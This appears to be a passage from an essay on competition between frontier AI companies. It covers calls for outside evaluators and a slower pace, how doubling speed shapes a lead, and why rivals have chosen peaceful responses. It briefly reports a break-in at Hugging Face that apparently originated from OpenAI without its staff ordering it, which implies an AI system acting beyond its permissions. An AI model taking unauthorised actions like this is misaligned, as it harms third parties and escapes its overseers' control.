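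On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators with enough access could measure a company's internal lead, which public comparisons miss. Slower progress would also reduce the advantage of a four-month lead. If capability doubled every four months, the leader would be twice as capable as a competitor four months behind, but only 1.4 times as capable if it doubled every eight. A company may be reluctant to slow down first, because competitors who didn't slow down would catch up.

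None of these responses is aggression of the kind that Tymes and Vinge feared. Asking for access, buying computers and negotiating are peaceful. Distillation copies a model without permission, but the developer who does it wants to catch up with the leader rather than destroy it. Spying gave Stalin a similar alternative to war during the American atomic monopoly. The American order was coercive and harmed foreign customers who had done nothing wrong, but the government directed it at a company in its own country and withdrew it in less than three weeks.

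The break-in at Hugging Face was the closest thing to an attack. It came from OpenAI, one of the leading companies, rather than from anyone left behind, and OpenAI's staff had not ordered it. It therefore doesn't support the claim that a gap in power leads people to attack, but it does show that a company's lead can endanger others without hostile intent.

The lack of aggression fits the bargaining model, in which a side attacks only if it expects to lose a lot of power quickly. Rivals who are four to seven months behind, and who have seen earlier gaps close, have little reason to attack. They might behave differently if they thought the next lead would be permanent. Anthropic's first announcement of Glasswing could encourage that belief, since it said the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. The public record can't rule out secret sabotage.
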